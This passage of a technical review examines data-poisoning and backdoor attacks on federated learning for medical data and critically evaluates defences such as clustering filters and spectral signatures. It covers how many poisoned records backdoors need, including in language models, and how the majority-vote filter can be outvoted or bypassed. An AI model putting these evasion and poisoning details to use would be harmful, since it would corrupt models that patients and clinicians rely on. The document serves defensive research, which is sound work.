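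*A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes this fading in an attack where a single malicious client amplified its own training to overcome the averaging. The backdoor lasted only if the client took part in every round. A malicious data provider, who controls records but not software, cannot amplify the training and has to rely on accumulation.

### A backdoor in ECG recordings

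*SoK* experiments with both central and federated training on the same heart data. The data are 8,528 single-lead ECG recordings from a 2017 competition, made with a consumer device and each lasting between 9 seconds and just over a minute. The model sorts them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms and noise. The attacker used a short cosine wave as the trigger and aimed to make the model classify recordings as atrial fibrillation, which would cause false alarms.

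In central training, a trigger covering 2% of the recording's length had no effect when 1% of the training data contained it. When 5% contained it, the attack success rate was 97.67%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.08% to 83.05%.

For the federated version, 100 clients trained the model with FedAvg for 100 rounds, with 20 picked at random each round. The table shows how the results varied with the share of clients that had poisoned records and the share of those clients' records that were poisoned. Multiplying the two gives the overall share of poisoned records if all clients hold the same number of records.

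| Clients with poison | Poisoned share of their records | Overall share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 22.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 60.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 71.0% |

Poisoning 5% of all records gave the backdoor a 97.67% success rate in central training and 17.0% in the federation. Averaging probably explains part of the difference, but the federated model was also less well trained, with a clean accuracy of only 70.2% before any attack. A model that makes so many mistakes will label some recordings as atrial fibrillation even without a backdoor. *SoK* does not report how often the unpoisoned federated model did this, so some of the lower success rates may not be due to the backdoor at all.

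In *SoK*'s results, poisoning worked better when it affected a larger share of each affected client's data. The paper concludes that success also rises consistently with the share of poisoned clients, but with 10% of records poisoned, going from 20% to 50% of clients lowered the success rate from 22.8% to 17.0%. The results look noisy, since clean accuracy was higher in two of the poisoned runs than without an attack, so a gap of a few points probably means little.

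### Backdoors in medical images

*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest federated figures. The study used CLIP, a vision–language model trained to match pictures with text on 400 million image–caption pairs. Five clients kept CLIP's image-reading part fixed and trained only the final classifying layer, for 50 rounds, on non-IID data. The images showed bowel tissue (PathMNIST), kidney cells (TissueMNIST) and organs in CT scans (OrganAMNIST).

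The study compared FedAvg with three alternatives. FedProx penalises clients for moving too far from the shared model. FedBN lets each client keep its own normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, and FedPer lets each client keep its own classifying layer. The ranges below cover three strengths of attack.

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Attack success rate |
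|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, FedAvg | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.93% |
| PathMNIST, FedProx | 75.5% | 76.0–76.3% | 50.7–56.0% |
| PathMNIST, FedBN | 72.9% | 37.3–41.5% | 49.1–65.8% |
| PathMNIST, FedPer | 75.8% | 82.2–83.0% | 9.4–11.4% |
| TissueMNIST, FedAvg | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
| TissueMNIST, FedProx | 46.0% | 43.5–45.0% | 99.8–99.98% |
| TissueMNIST, FedBN | 41.7% | 41.2–41.9% | 97.0–99.7% |
| TissueMNIST, FedPer | 46.0% | 32.1% | 100% |

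Fime and colleagues take the FedAvg results as evidence of severe vulnerability to triggers, but the results look more like those of a broken model that gives nearly every image the attacker's label, with or without a trigger. Such a model automatically scores close to 100% on attack success. A working backdoor would leave clean accuracy more or less intact, but here it collapsed, and the results were identical at all three attack strengths.

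The FedPer result on TissueMNIST supports the same conclusion. Under FedPer, clients share only the part of the model that stays fixed, so poison should not be able to spread from one client to another. The attack still had a 100% success rate, and clean accuracy was 32.07%, the same as under FedAvg.

The FedProx result is better evidence of a hidden backdoor. On PathMNIST, its clean accuracy barely changed, yet about half of the triggered images were classified as the attacker wanted. A hospital that checked only clean accuracy would have missed it. On OrganAMNIST, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% under FedPer to 70.78% under FedAvg, where clean accuracy again collapsed. Fime and colleagues do not report how many records they poisoned, so their experiment does not help establish how many an attacker needs.

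### Number or proportion?

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a healthcare model, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They also say that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples, not on their proportion. If that were true everywhere, adding clean data would offer no protection, and a federation with a thousand hospitals would be as easy to poison as one with ten.

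The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of their training text. Number also mattered more than proportion when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on varying amounts of clean data.

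The support for other kinds of model is much weaker. For image networks, Abtahi and colleagues cite BadNets, an early paper on image backdoors. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, they cite a 2018 paper, published two years before vision transformers were introduced. For federated learning, they state that 250 samples from one malicious client are enough, but they cite a 2023 paper by Wan, Wallace and colleagues on poisoning language models during instruction tuning, which did not test a federation. None of their entries covers heart or motion signals.

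*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark study, found that an attack's success can depend strongly on dataset size even when the poisoned percentage stays the same. This is a good reason not to rely on percentages alone, but it does not show that the number of poisoned records alone determines whether an attack succeeds.

Abtahi and colleagues explain their claim by counting exposures. Three to five passes through the training data expose a model to 250 poisoned samples a total of 750 to 1,250 times, however much clean data there is. In central training, each exposure changes the one model directly. In FedAvg, an exposure changes one client's copy, and the server then multiplies the change by that client's weight. The same 1,250 exposures therefore have less effect on the shared model if they all happen at one client out of fifty.

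The ECG experiment allows a rough test of this claim. If all 8,528 recordings had gone into training, 5% would be about 430 recordings, towards the top of the 100-to-500 range. That many gave a success rate of 97.67% in central training but only 17.0% when spread over half of the federation's clients. About 340 recordings, concentrated in a fifth of the clients, gave 42.3%. Label flipping fits the claim even less well, since the 296 relabelled circles in *Federated Art Chase* had no effect.

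Experiments on federated language models do not clearly support the claim either. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) reports attack success rates below 1% when 10% of clients had poisoned data and above 60% when 40% did, with 10% of each affected client's data poisoned. The number of poisoned records rose with the number of affected clients, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

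The claim is most plausible for large clients. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' examples, one of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 records, 250 of them poisoned. Those 250 are 1.25% of the hospital's data and could easily escape notice, but the paper cites no experiment showing that they would be enough under FedAvg.

A single wearable holds few records. On a monitor with 600 labelled beats, 250 poisoned ones would be 42% of the data, and a client in the ECG experiment held at most about 85 recordings. An attacker who wants a few hundred poisoned records in a network of such devices therefore has to spread them over many clients. Each monitor then holds only a handful, which may be too few for a filter to recognise as a group unless the devices can compare their findings.

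## Filtering records by clustering across devices

In November 2022, Chen and colleagues proposed Federated Data Sanitization Defense, a way for medical devices to compare records without pooling them. Each client groups similar records and discards any record whose label differs from the most common label in its group. A server matches groups across clients.

The method looks for records whose appearance does not match their label. The early layers of a neural network respond to simple patterns, such as edges in an image or slopes in an ECG trace, and the later layers combine these into a classification. Chen and colleagues use a handwritten 8 to illustrate that poisoning an image barely changes the output of the early layers, the "shallow features", but greatly changes the output of the later ones. If somebody relabels a normal heartbeat as an arrhythmia, its shallow features should therefore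 still group it with the normal beats, whose labels differ from its own. The same should be true of a beat with a small trigger and a false label.

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Each client passes its records through the early layers of a shared network to obtain their shallow features.
2. It sorts the features into clusters with an algorithm called *k*-means.
3. It sends the centre of each cluster to the server. (The centres reveal something about the patients, which is a separate problem.)
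4. The server merges the centres from all the clients into common groups, using a procedure called *k*-FED.
5. Each client gives each cluster the label that most of its records have.
6. It discards the records in the cluster that have any other label.
7. The clients train the shared model on the remaining records with FedAvg.

The method requires the number of classes in the client's data, but no prior information about the type of attack. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker poisons only a small part of one class.

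In step 1, the clients need a trained network before they can filter records, but if they train it together, they train it on unfiltered records. Chen and colleagues don't explain how to avoid this or which layers supply the features. They also didn't test how much it matters, though the problem may be mild because early layers tend to learn general patterns.

### Clustering on one device

The *k*-means algorithm divides records into *k* clusters so that each record is close to the centre of its own cluster, the centre being the average of the cluster's records. Write *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for the features of the *n* records, and *μ*(1) to *μ*(*n*) for the centres of the clusters they belong to. The algorithm tries to minimise the cost

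*φ* = ‖*a*₁ − *μ*(1)‖² + ‖*a*₂ − *μ*(2)‖² + … + ‖*a*ₙ − *μ*(*n*)‖²

which is the total squared distance from the records to their centres. The usual method starts with *k* rough centres and repeats two operations until nothing changes. It assigns each record to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its records.

In this invented example, a monitor describes each beat by a single feature, the width of its main spike, and has five beats with widths of 80, 90, 100, 150 and 170 milliseconds. It looks for two clusters, starting with centres at 80 and 90. In the first pass, only the first beat is closest to 80, so the other four form a cluster with an average of 127.5. The squared distances from the beats to their cluster averages add up to 4,475. In the second pass, the beats at 90 and 100 are closer to the first centre, so they join its cluster. The centres become 90 and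 160, and the sum drops to 400. Further passes don't change the clusters, and the monitor has separated narrow beats from wide ones without using labels.

### Merging the clusters at the server

The server now has a list of centres from every monitor and has to work out which ones describe the same kind of beat. Chen and colleagues took the procedure for this from Dennis, Li and Smith (2021), in *Heterogeneity for the Win*. Their *k*-FED is a "one-shot" method, meaning that each device sends its centres only once. To form *k* groups, the server

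- takes all the centres from any one device as its starting points;
- adds the centre that is farthest from the starting points it already has, and repeats this until it has *k*;
- assigns every centre from every device to the nearest starting point.

Each record then belongs to the same group as the centre of its cluster.

Suppose the server is sorting cluster centres into two groups. Monitor A sends centres at 90 and 160 milliseconds, and monitor B sends 95 and 155. Monitor C is on a wearer with no arrhythmia, so it looks for one cluster and sends 93. If the server starts with monitor C, it uses 93 as its first starting point and the farthest centre from it, 160, as its second. It then correctly puts 90, 93 and 95 in one group and 155 and 160 in the other.

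Suppose that monitor C, like the others, sorts its beats into two clusters. It splits its normal beats in half and sends the centres, 85 and 100. If the server starts with monitor C, it uses those two centres as its only starting points. The centres at 95, 155 and 160 are all closer to 100 than to 85, so normal beats and arrhythmias end up in the same group.

Dennis and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each device knows how many clusters its own data contain. Chen and colleagues' algorithm also takes a separate number for each client, but their experiments used ten for every client on one dataset and eight on the other. That is reasonable if every client holds every class. A heart monitor often wouldn't hold every class, and its wearer may not know which rhythms it has recorded.

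### How far apart the clusters need to be

Dennis and colleagues proved that *k*-FED groups nearly all records correctly if the clusters are far enough apart. The proof builds on a condition for *k*-means on a single dataset, which Chen and colleagues use for the clusters on each client. For any two clusters *r* and *s*, it is

‖*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ₛ‖ ≥ *c*·(Δᵣ + Δₛ), where Δᵣ = √*k* · ‖*A* − *Ā*‖ / √*n*ᵣ

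The left side is the distance between the two centres. Each row of the table *A* holds the features of one record. *Ā* is the same table with each record replaced by the centre of its cluster, so *A* − *Ā* contains each record's deviation from its centre. The norm ‖*A* − *Ā*‖ measures the spread in the direction where it is greatest, and *n*ᵣ is the number of records in cluster *r*. Roughly, Δᵣ is a standard deviation multiplied by √*k*, and the two centres have to be *c* times the sum of their clusters' Δ values apart.

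If two clusters each contain 100 beats, described only by spike width, and the standard deviation within each cluster is 10 milliseconds, then the norm is √(200 × 10²), or about 141. Δ is therefore √2 × 141/√100 = 20 for each cluster, and the centres have to be 40*c* milliseconds apart. Dennis and colleagues' proof works for any *c* of at least 100. Even at *c* = 100, the centres would have to be four seconds apart, while a whole heartbeat lasts less than one second.

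The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In simulations with bell-shaped clusters, Dennis and colleagues recovered the right groups with much smaller values of *c*. They also tested MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits that Chen and colleagues used as one of their two datasets, and found the separation "quite small" for every number of clusters they tried. In such cases they recommend *k*-FED as a rule of thumb that uses few resources but comes without the guarantee. Chen and colleagues have each client check the condition, but they don't give a value for *c* or explain what a client should do if the check fails.

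The full *k*-FED guarantee also depends on how the classes are distributed. It is most useful when each device holds at most √*k* of the *k* clusters, or three of the ten digits. Two clusters that never occur on the same device can then be closer together. If every device holds every cluster, the required distance grows in proportion to *k* instead of √*k*. Differences between clients therefore help *k*-FED, which is unusual because they generally cause trouble in federated learning.

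In *Jigsaw Game*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in tests with ten clients and 15 artificial clusters. On the dataset with the clearest clusters, *k*-FED's centres were on average 84.6 units from the true ones when the clients had similar data, and 59.4 when their data differed. Xu and colleagues' own method had errors of 1.0 and 6.8 in the same two cases. They also found *k*-FED highly sensitive to the number of clusters each client looks for. *k*-FED may therefore suit wearables better than large hospitals, because one person's heart usually produces only a few kinds of beat, whereas large hospitals see every kind.

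### The majority vote

After clustering, the monitor discards any record whose label differs from the majority label in its cluster. Suppose a cluster on one monitor contains 60 normal beats and an attacker relabels six of them as arrhythmias. The other 54 are still labelled normal, so the monitor discards the six false records. If the attacker relabels 31, the false labels become the majority, and the monitor discards the 29 correctly labelled beats and trains on the 31 false ones.

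The vote can also remove valid records when there is no attack. If a cluster mixes 60 normal beats with 40 genuine arrhythmias, the monitor discards all 40 arrhythmias. An attacker can exploit such a mixed cluster, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Beats in the cluster | False labels | Vote, normal to arrhythmia | Correct records discarded | False records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 normal | 6 normal beats labelled "arrhythmia" | 54 to 6 | 0 | 0 |
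| 60 normal | 31 normal beats labelled "arrhythmia" | 29 to 31 | 29 | 31 |
| 60 normal, 40 arrhythmias | None | 60 to 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 normal, 40 arrhythmias | 11 normal beats labelled "arrhythmia" | 49 to 51 | 49 | 11 |
| 60 normal, 40 arrhythmias | 10 arrhythmias labelled "normal" | 70 to 30 | 30 | 10 |

In the fourth row, the attacker needs only 11 false labels to win the vote, instead of 31, because the labels of the genuine arrhythmias count toward the same side.

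The fifth row is more worrying, because the filter makes the attack stronger. Before filtering, only a quarter of the arrhythmias in the cluster have false labels. By the simple calculation for label flipping, that is too few to change the model's answer. But the monitor discards the 30 arrhythmias with correct labels and keeps the ten falsely labelled "normal", so only mislabelled arrhythmias from that cluster reach the model.

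A backdoor can also get past the vote if its trigger is large or distinctive, because the trigger may change the shallow features so much that the poisoned beats form their own cluster. These beats all have the attacker's label, so the vote is unanimous and the monitor keeps them. The filter therefore works best against triggers too small to affect the clustering.

The server's contribution is less clear. As Chen and colleagues define the vote, each client counts only the labels of its own records, and *k*-FED groups whole clusters without moving records between them. The merge therefore changes which records a monitor discards only when two of its own clusters join the same group and their labels are counted together. Otherwise, the monitor would discard the same records without a server.

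The server could help catch more false records by pooling the clients' votes. Suppose ten monitors each have a matching cluster of 60 normal beats, and an attacker relabels 31 of the beats on one monitor. That monitor would choose the wrong label on its own, but the pooled vote would be 569 to 31 for "normal", so the monitor would discard the 31 false records. However, the monitors would have to report how many arrhythmias they have recorded, and a compromised monitor could report false counts.

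*ProtegoFed* (2026), a later filter for training language models, uses the server's information more directly. Each client takes a shared centre, computed across all clients, and adds it to its own records as if it were another record. The client then clusters them again and keeps only the cluster that contains the shared centre. It can therefore identify its clean cluster even if most of its records are poisoned, provided that the shared centre is clean.

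### How many genuine records the vote discards

Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of the final model but not how many genuine records their filter removed. That number can be roughly estimated from purity, which studies of clustering often measure. *An empirical comparison between stochastic and deterministic centroid initialisation for K-Means variations* (2019) defines a cluster's purity as the share of its records that belong to its most common class. Overall purity is the average across clusters, weighted by size. If all the labels are correct, the vote discards every record outside its cluster's most common class, so the share of genuine records lost is 1 minus the overall purity.

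*A cutting plane algorithm for globally solving low dimensional k-means clustering problems* (2024) gives purity figures for 100 sevens and 100 nines from MNIST. A standard version of *k*-means had a purity of 0.67, so the vote would discard 66 of the 200 images even though none of them was poisoned. The best possible *k*-means solution had a purity of 0.81, so the vote would still discard 38. Most devices would use the standard version because finding the best solution is much harder.

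Purity can also vary greatly between clusters. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) describes four clusters of MNIST images that roughly matched four digits. The purest was 94.0% ones and the least pure was 62.4% eights. The vote would discard 6.0% of the purest cluster and 37.6% of the least pure, mostly images that look like a different digit.

*Fed-BRDECS* (Park, Klabjan and colleagues, 2026) includes the test closest to Chen and colleagues' set-up, with ten clients and all ten digits. It reports clustering accuracy, which is stricter than purity because each cluster has to match a different digit. Purity is therefore at least as high as accuracy, and the share of records that the vote discards is at most 1 minus the accuracy. When the clients had similar data, the best method that didn't learn its own features had an accuracy of 0.4914, so the vote could discard up to about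 30,500 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. When the clients first trained a network together to produce features and then ran *k*-FED on them, the accuracy was 0.8155, which lowers the maximum to about 11,100 images. The second figure is probably the better guide because Chen and colleagues use learned features too, though from a different network.

Newer methods do better on easy images. *Converge to Surprise* (2026) reports that a self-supervised network, which learns without labels, sorted MNIST test images into ten clusters that were each 97% to 99.7% pure. The vote would discard at most 3% of any such cluster. Purity was lower on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images in which several classes differ only in fine texture. Park and colleagues also tested their own method on four datasets with non-IID clients. Its average accuracy was 0.6889, so the vote could still discard up to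 31% of the records.

Better features may not solve the problem if a class contains several different kinds of record. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) reports a purity of only about 0.37 for *k*-means on broad image categories, even with features taken near the end of a trained network. The vote would discard almost two thirds of those images. The "normal" class in an arrhythmia dataset may be similarly broad, since normal beats differ between wearers.

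One possible solution is to use more clusters than classes. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (2026) shows that this can make *k*-means clusters more uniform on MNIST. But an attacker needs fewer false labels to form a majority in a small cluster. If a monitor splits the 60 normal beats into six clusters of ten, an attacker who relabels six beats in one cluster makes the false label the majority there. The monitor then discards the four correctly labelled beats and keeps the six mislabelled ones, all of which it would have caught if the 60 beats had formed a single cluster. With one record per cluster, purity is perfect and the filter never removes anything.

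### Tests against three screening methods

Chen and colleagues tested the filter on MNIST and on ChestMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. The server picked eight of the ten clients in each round. The attacks were label flips (3 to 2 on MNIST and "Mass" to "Nodule" on the X-rays), backdoors made by changing a few pixels, and a hybrid of the two.

The table compares the filter with three methods that screen updates at the server. AUROR splits the updates into two clusters and uses only the larger one, FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, and Krum keeps the one update closest to its neighbours. Each cell gives the model's accuracy followed by the attack success rate, both in per cent.

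| Dataset and attack | AUROR | FoolsGold | Krum | Clustering filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, label flips | 88.46 / 35.30 | 90.43 / 14.39 | 90.67 / 11.42 | 92.43 / 2.32 |
| MNIST, backdoor | 80.13 / 22.48 | 82.61 / 18.54 | 81.54 / 3.47 | 86.23 / 4.33 |
| MNIST, hybrid | 82.53 / 41.36 | 84.22 / 14.76 | 84.46 / 9.67 | 87.35 / 5.24 |
| ChestMNIST, label flips | 82.21 / 43.29 | 85.43 / 18.39 | 84.67 / 16.42 | 87.43 / 4.32 |
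| ChestMNIST, backdoor | 76.13 / 24.73 | 84.49 / 19.72 | 82.65 / 5.47 | 85.76 / 7.72 |
| ChestMNIST, hybrid | 80.25 / 46.81 | 83.09 / 18.42 | 82.16 / 11.67 | 84.29 / 6.87 |

The filter had the highest accuracy in all six tests. It also had the lowest attack success rate against label flips and hybrid attacks, with a wide lead over the next best method on label flips. Krum had a lower attack success rate against backdoors on both datasets. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, so the smaller gaps, such as 3.47% against 4.33%, may be due to chance.

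The filter has an advantage in this comparison because it has access to every record and label, while the other three have only the updates. The experiment also assumes that even the attacked clients run the filter faithfully, so the results apply to a malicious data provider but not to a compromised client. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) cites research indicating that data sanitisation works only if the federation consists of institutions with strong authentication and each client cleans its own data. A network of consumer wearables would rarely meet those conditions.

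The tables also don't show how the model performs with no attack or how often the attacks succeed with no defence. The success rates under AUROR suggest that the label flips had some effect, but they don't show how much of the improvement is due to the filter. Chen and colleagues do plot the accuracy of undefended FedAvg under the backdoor attack on ChestMNIST. They describe it as very close to their own method's accuracy, and take this as evidence that discarding records did not harm the model.

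That conclusion is harder to accept for MNIST, where 92.43% is a modest score. Dennis and colleagues trained a small network with FedAvg on digits rotated by up to 270 degrees, which should be harder to recognise, and got about 95%. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the shortfall to the filter, but discarded records are one possible explanation. Accuracy was also about six points lower under the backdoor attack than under label flipping. It fell with the other three defences too, which suggests the backdoor was quite crude.

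### When most clients hold poison

Chen and colleagues also varied the share of participating clients that were adversarial, using only MNIST. Each round had eight clients, so 25%, 50% and 75% correspond to two, four and six adversarial clients. The cells again show accuracy and attack success rate in per cent.

| Adversarial clients | Label flips | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 91.23 / 3.42 | 84.23 / 5.34 |
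| 50% | 89.14 / 4.21 | 82.45 / 7.42 |
| 75% | 87.14 / 7.21 | 80.67 / 9.36 |

Methods that compare clients with one another generally need most of them to be honest, but a client that filters its own records by voting needs only a majority of correct labels in each cluster. In principle, it doesn't matter how many other clients hold poisoned records. Consistent with this, attack success stayed below 10% even when three quarters of the clients were adversarial. However, Chen and colleagues didn't run the other three defences under these conditions, so the filter's advantage over them is untested.

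The test may also be easier than it sounds. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of each adversarial client's records they poisoned. If it was a tenth of the threes, for example, less than 1% of all training records would be false even with 75% of clients adversarial. More than 90% of the threes would still be labelled correctly, and label flipping at that level might do little harm even without a filter.

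Under label flipping, accuracy fell by about four points between the lowest and highest shares of adversarial clients, and attack success roughly doubled. Accuracy should hardly have changed if the filter had removed only a few records mislabelled as threes from each client, so some poisoned records got through or the filter removed records that the model needed.

### From digits and X-rays to heart monitors

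Chen and colleagues write about wearables, but they tested no wearable or sensor data. Both datasets consist of 28-by-28-pixel images. They simulated all ten clients on one server with four graphics cards. Their timing results measure how long the model takes to run inference on a batch of records. They acknowledge that the filter needs extra time but don't report how much, so the results don't show whether a monitor or a phone could run the filter.

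The only medical evidence for the method comes from ChestMNIST, which suits it poorly. Chen and colleagues treat ChestMNIST as a dataset with eight classes. *MedMNIST v2* (2021), which documents the dataset, lists 14 disease labels and describes the task as "multi-label", meaning that the model gives a separate yes or no for each disease. The number eight may come from an earlier version of the source collection, ChestX-ray14. *DeepChest* (2025) describes ChestX-ray14 as an expansion of ChestX-ray8 and confirms that one image can have several of the 14 labels.

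A majority vote isn't designed for images with several labels. An X-ray can show both a mass and a nodule, so "Nodule" is a correct label whether or not an attacker has removed "Mass". If the majority label in the image's cluster is a third disease, the vote might discard the image even though all its labels are correct. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they reduced the 14 labels to eight classes, so it is also unclear what their accuracy of 87.43% measures.

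A further problem is that most of the collection's images are labelled "no finding". *Many-to-One Distribution Learning and K-Nearest Neighbor Smoothing for Thoracic Disease Identification* (2021) reports that 51,708 of the 112,120 images, or about 46%, show at least one disease. If the clusters reflected a patient's build or position instead of disease, "no finding" would be the most common label in nearly all of them, and the vote would discard almost every image of a sick patient. Chen and colleagues may have left out the images with no findings, but they don't mention doing so.

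The clusters may well not reflect the disease, because the images are so small. The originals are 1,024 pixels wide, so each pixel in ChestMNIST covers an area about 37 original pixels across. A mass and a nodule differ mainly in size, and a small nodule could disappear. The shallow features would then contain little information to separate the two classes that the attack confuses.

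## Other ways to find poisoned records on the device

Chen and colleagues' clustering filter depends on genuine records of the same class having similar features in a network's early layers. Other filters check where a record lies among the network's later features, how badly the model fits it, how it would change the model's parameters, or whether training on it makes the model perform worse on trusted records.

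Researchers developed most of these ideas for data held in one place. In a federation, each client has fewer records to compare and may have no trained model to supply the features before the first round.

### Position in feature space

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, noticed that a network trained on poisoned data tends to amplify the trigger internally, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Their filter first trains the network on all the data, including the poisoned records, and then goes through the classes one at a time.

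1. It takes the features of every record with that label from one of the network's late layers and subtracts their average.
2. It finds the direction *v* in which the features vary most.
3. It gives each record the score *τ* = ((*r* − *r̄*)·*v*)², where *r* is the record's features and *r̄* is the class average.
4. It removes the records with the highest scores.

The network then trains again from scratch on what is left.

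Suppose a class contains eight genuine beats with a value of about 1 along *v* and two poisoned beats with a value of about 5. The average is 1.8, so each genuine beat scores 0.64 and each poisoned beat 10.24. The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned records, and the filter removes 1.5 times that many. With a limit of two, it removes both poisoned beats and one genuine beat.

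Tran and colleagues proved that this works if the poisoned records are far enough from the genuine ones:

‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the average features of the genuine and poisoned records, *σ* is the largest standard deviation within either group in any direction, and *ε* is the poisoned share of the class. The averages have to be about 7.7 standard deviations apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24.5 if only 1% is.

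They tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes. With 500 poisoned images in the target class, the filter missed at most seven. With 250, it usually missed very few, but it missed 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the attack success rate was usually within about one percentage point of the error rate of an unpoisoned model.

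The filter needs a network that has already learned the backdoor. It failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the pixels, because ordinary differences between photographs hid the trigger.

The filter also removes the same number of records from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. This has little effect when each class has 5,000 images. But if a monitor has 600 beats, only 30 of them in the arrhythmia class, and the limit is 20 poisoned records, the filter would remove 30 beats from each class, including every beat labelled as an arrhythmia.

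Researchers still use the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models of computer code. But the method can fail badly when the poison doesn't stand out. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) poisoned 100 of 800 images with a trigger that was not visible in the training data. The method flagged 135 images, and for most pairs of classes none of them was poisoned.

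Activation clustering uses similar features, but splits each class into two clusters and usually treats the smaller one as poison. It doesn't require a record's label to differ from its neighbours' labels, so it can catch beats that form their own cluster because they share a distinctive trigger, which Chen and colleagues' vote misses. But any class can be split into two clusters, poisoned or not, so the filter needs a way to tell when the split is meaningless.

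### Loss, and the effect on trusted records

The loss measures the model's error on a record. With cross-entropy it is −ln(*c*), where *c* is the probability the model assigns to the supplied label. If a two-class model assigns a 90% probability to a beat being dangerous, the label "dangerous" gives a loss of 0.11 and the label "normal" gives 2.30. Removing the records with the highest loss is therefore an obvious way to filter out flipped labels, and it takes little extra computation because training calculates the loss anyway.

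Filtering by loss works much less well against subtler poison. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied photographs with plausible labels and barely visible changes, designed to make a model misclassify one particular image. Dropping the photographs with the highest loss removed many clean ones and failed to eliminate the harmful ones. Backdoors may also escape a loss filter after a little training, because a trigger is easy to learn and the model soon fits the records that contain it.

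Rejection on negative impact, which researchers developed for spam filters, directly measures how much a record harms the model. The defender trains the model with and without the record, compares the two versions on a trusted validation set, and rejects the record if it lowers accuracy.

The test is slow and not very sensitive. A monitor with 600 beats would have to train about 600 extra models. With 200 trusted beats, accuracy can only change in steps of half a percentage point, and one false record among 600 will rarely change it at all. Testing records in batches would help with both problems but wouldn't show which record in a batch is bad. The method also detects almost no backdoors, since the trusted records don't contain the trigger. Li and colleagues' server, which tests each client's model on trusted data, has the same weakness.

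### FL-PBM

Two filters from March 2026 adapt the search for unusual groups to federated learning. The one in *FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) runs on each client before training and doesn't need a trained model. It handles the images of each class separately.

1. The client adds a harmless pattern, the "benign trigger", to the images.
2. It reduces each image to a few numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the images vary most and records each image's position along them.
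3. It fits a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions to these positions and assigns each image to the more likely one.
4. It treats the larger group as genuine and the smaller one as suspect.
5. It accepts this division only if the two groups are very well separated.
6. It takes the benign trigger off again.
7. It deletes the suspect group and blurs parts of the remaining images that lie closest to it.

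Step 5 uses the silhouette score. For each image, let *a* be the average distance to the other images in its group and *b* the average distance to the images in the other group. The image's score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*)

and the client averages the scores of all the images. The average has to exceed 0.9, which roughly means that images must be ten times as far from the other group as from their own. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 8, the score is 0.875 and the client rejects the division. If *b* is 12, the score is 0.917 and the client accepts it.

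A threshold this strict protects clients with no poison, because the mixture would divide their images in two as well, but it may also let poison through. In earlier tests on language data, a different filter separated poisoned from genuine records almost perfectly with silhouette scores of only 0.53 to 0.69. Those tests used different features, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a division can be useful even when its score is well below 0.9. Wehbi and colleagues don't explain what happens to a class that fails the check.

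The blurring in step 7 is meant to weaken triggers that the deletion missed. The client picks the kept images nearest to the centre of the deleted group. If *d* is an image's distance from that centre and *D* is the largest such distance among the images picked, the strength of the blur is

*σ* = *σ*ₘᵢₙ + (1 − *d*/*D*)·(*σ*ₘₐₓ − *σ*ₘᵢₙ)

With blur limits of 0.5 and 2.5, images at distances of 2, 5 and 10 get blurs of 2.1, 1.5 and 0.5. The client blurs only the pixels where it suspects a trigger. To find them, it runs PCA on the deleted images and uses the pixels that contribute most to the main direction of variation.

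The role of the benign trigger is puzzling because PCA measures differences between images, so a pattern added identically to every image in a class has no effect on it. The benign trigger could matter if it covers some of the original pixels or if only some images receive it, but Wehbi and colleagues don't report a test without it. The search for the trigger's pixels is puzzling for the same reason. If every deleted image has the same triangle in the same corner, the triangle doesn't vary between them, and PCA would tend to point to something else.

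### Results on traffic signs

Wehbi and colleagues tested FL-PBM on images of German and Belgian traffic signs, using the ten largest classes of each dataset. The trigger was a half-transparent triangle, five pixels on a side, in a corner of the image. In every round, 30% of the chosen clients were malicious and had poisoned between 30% and 70% of their images of the source class. Training lasted 200 rounds.

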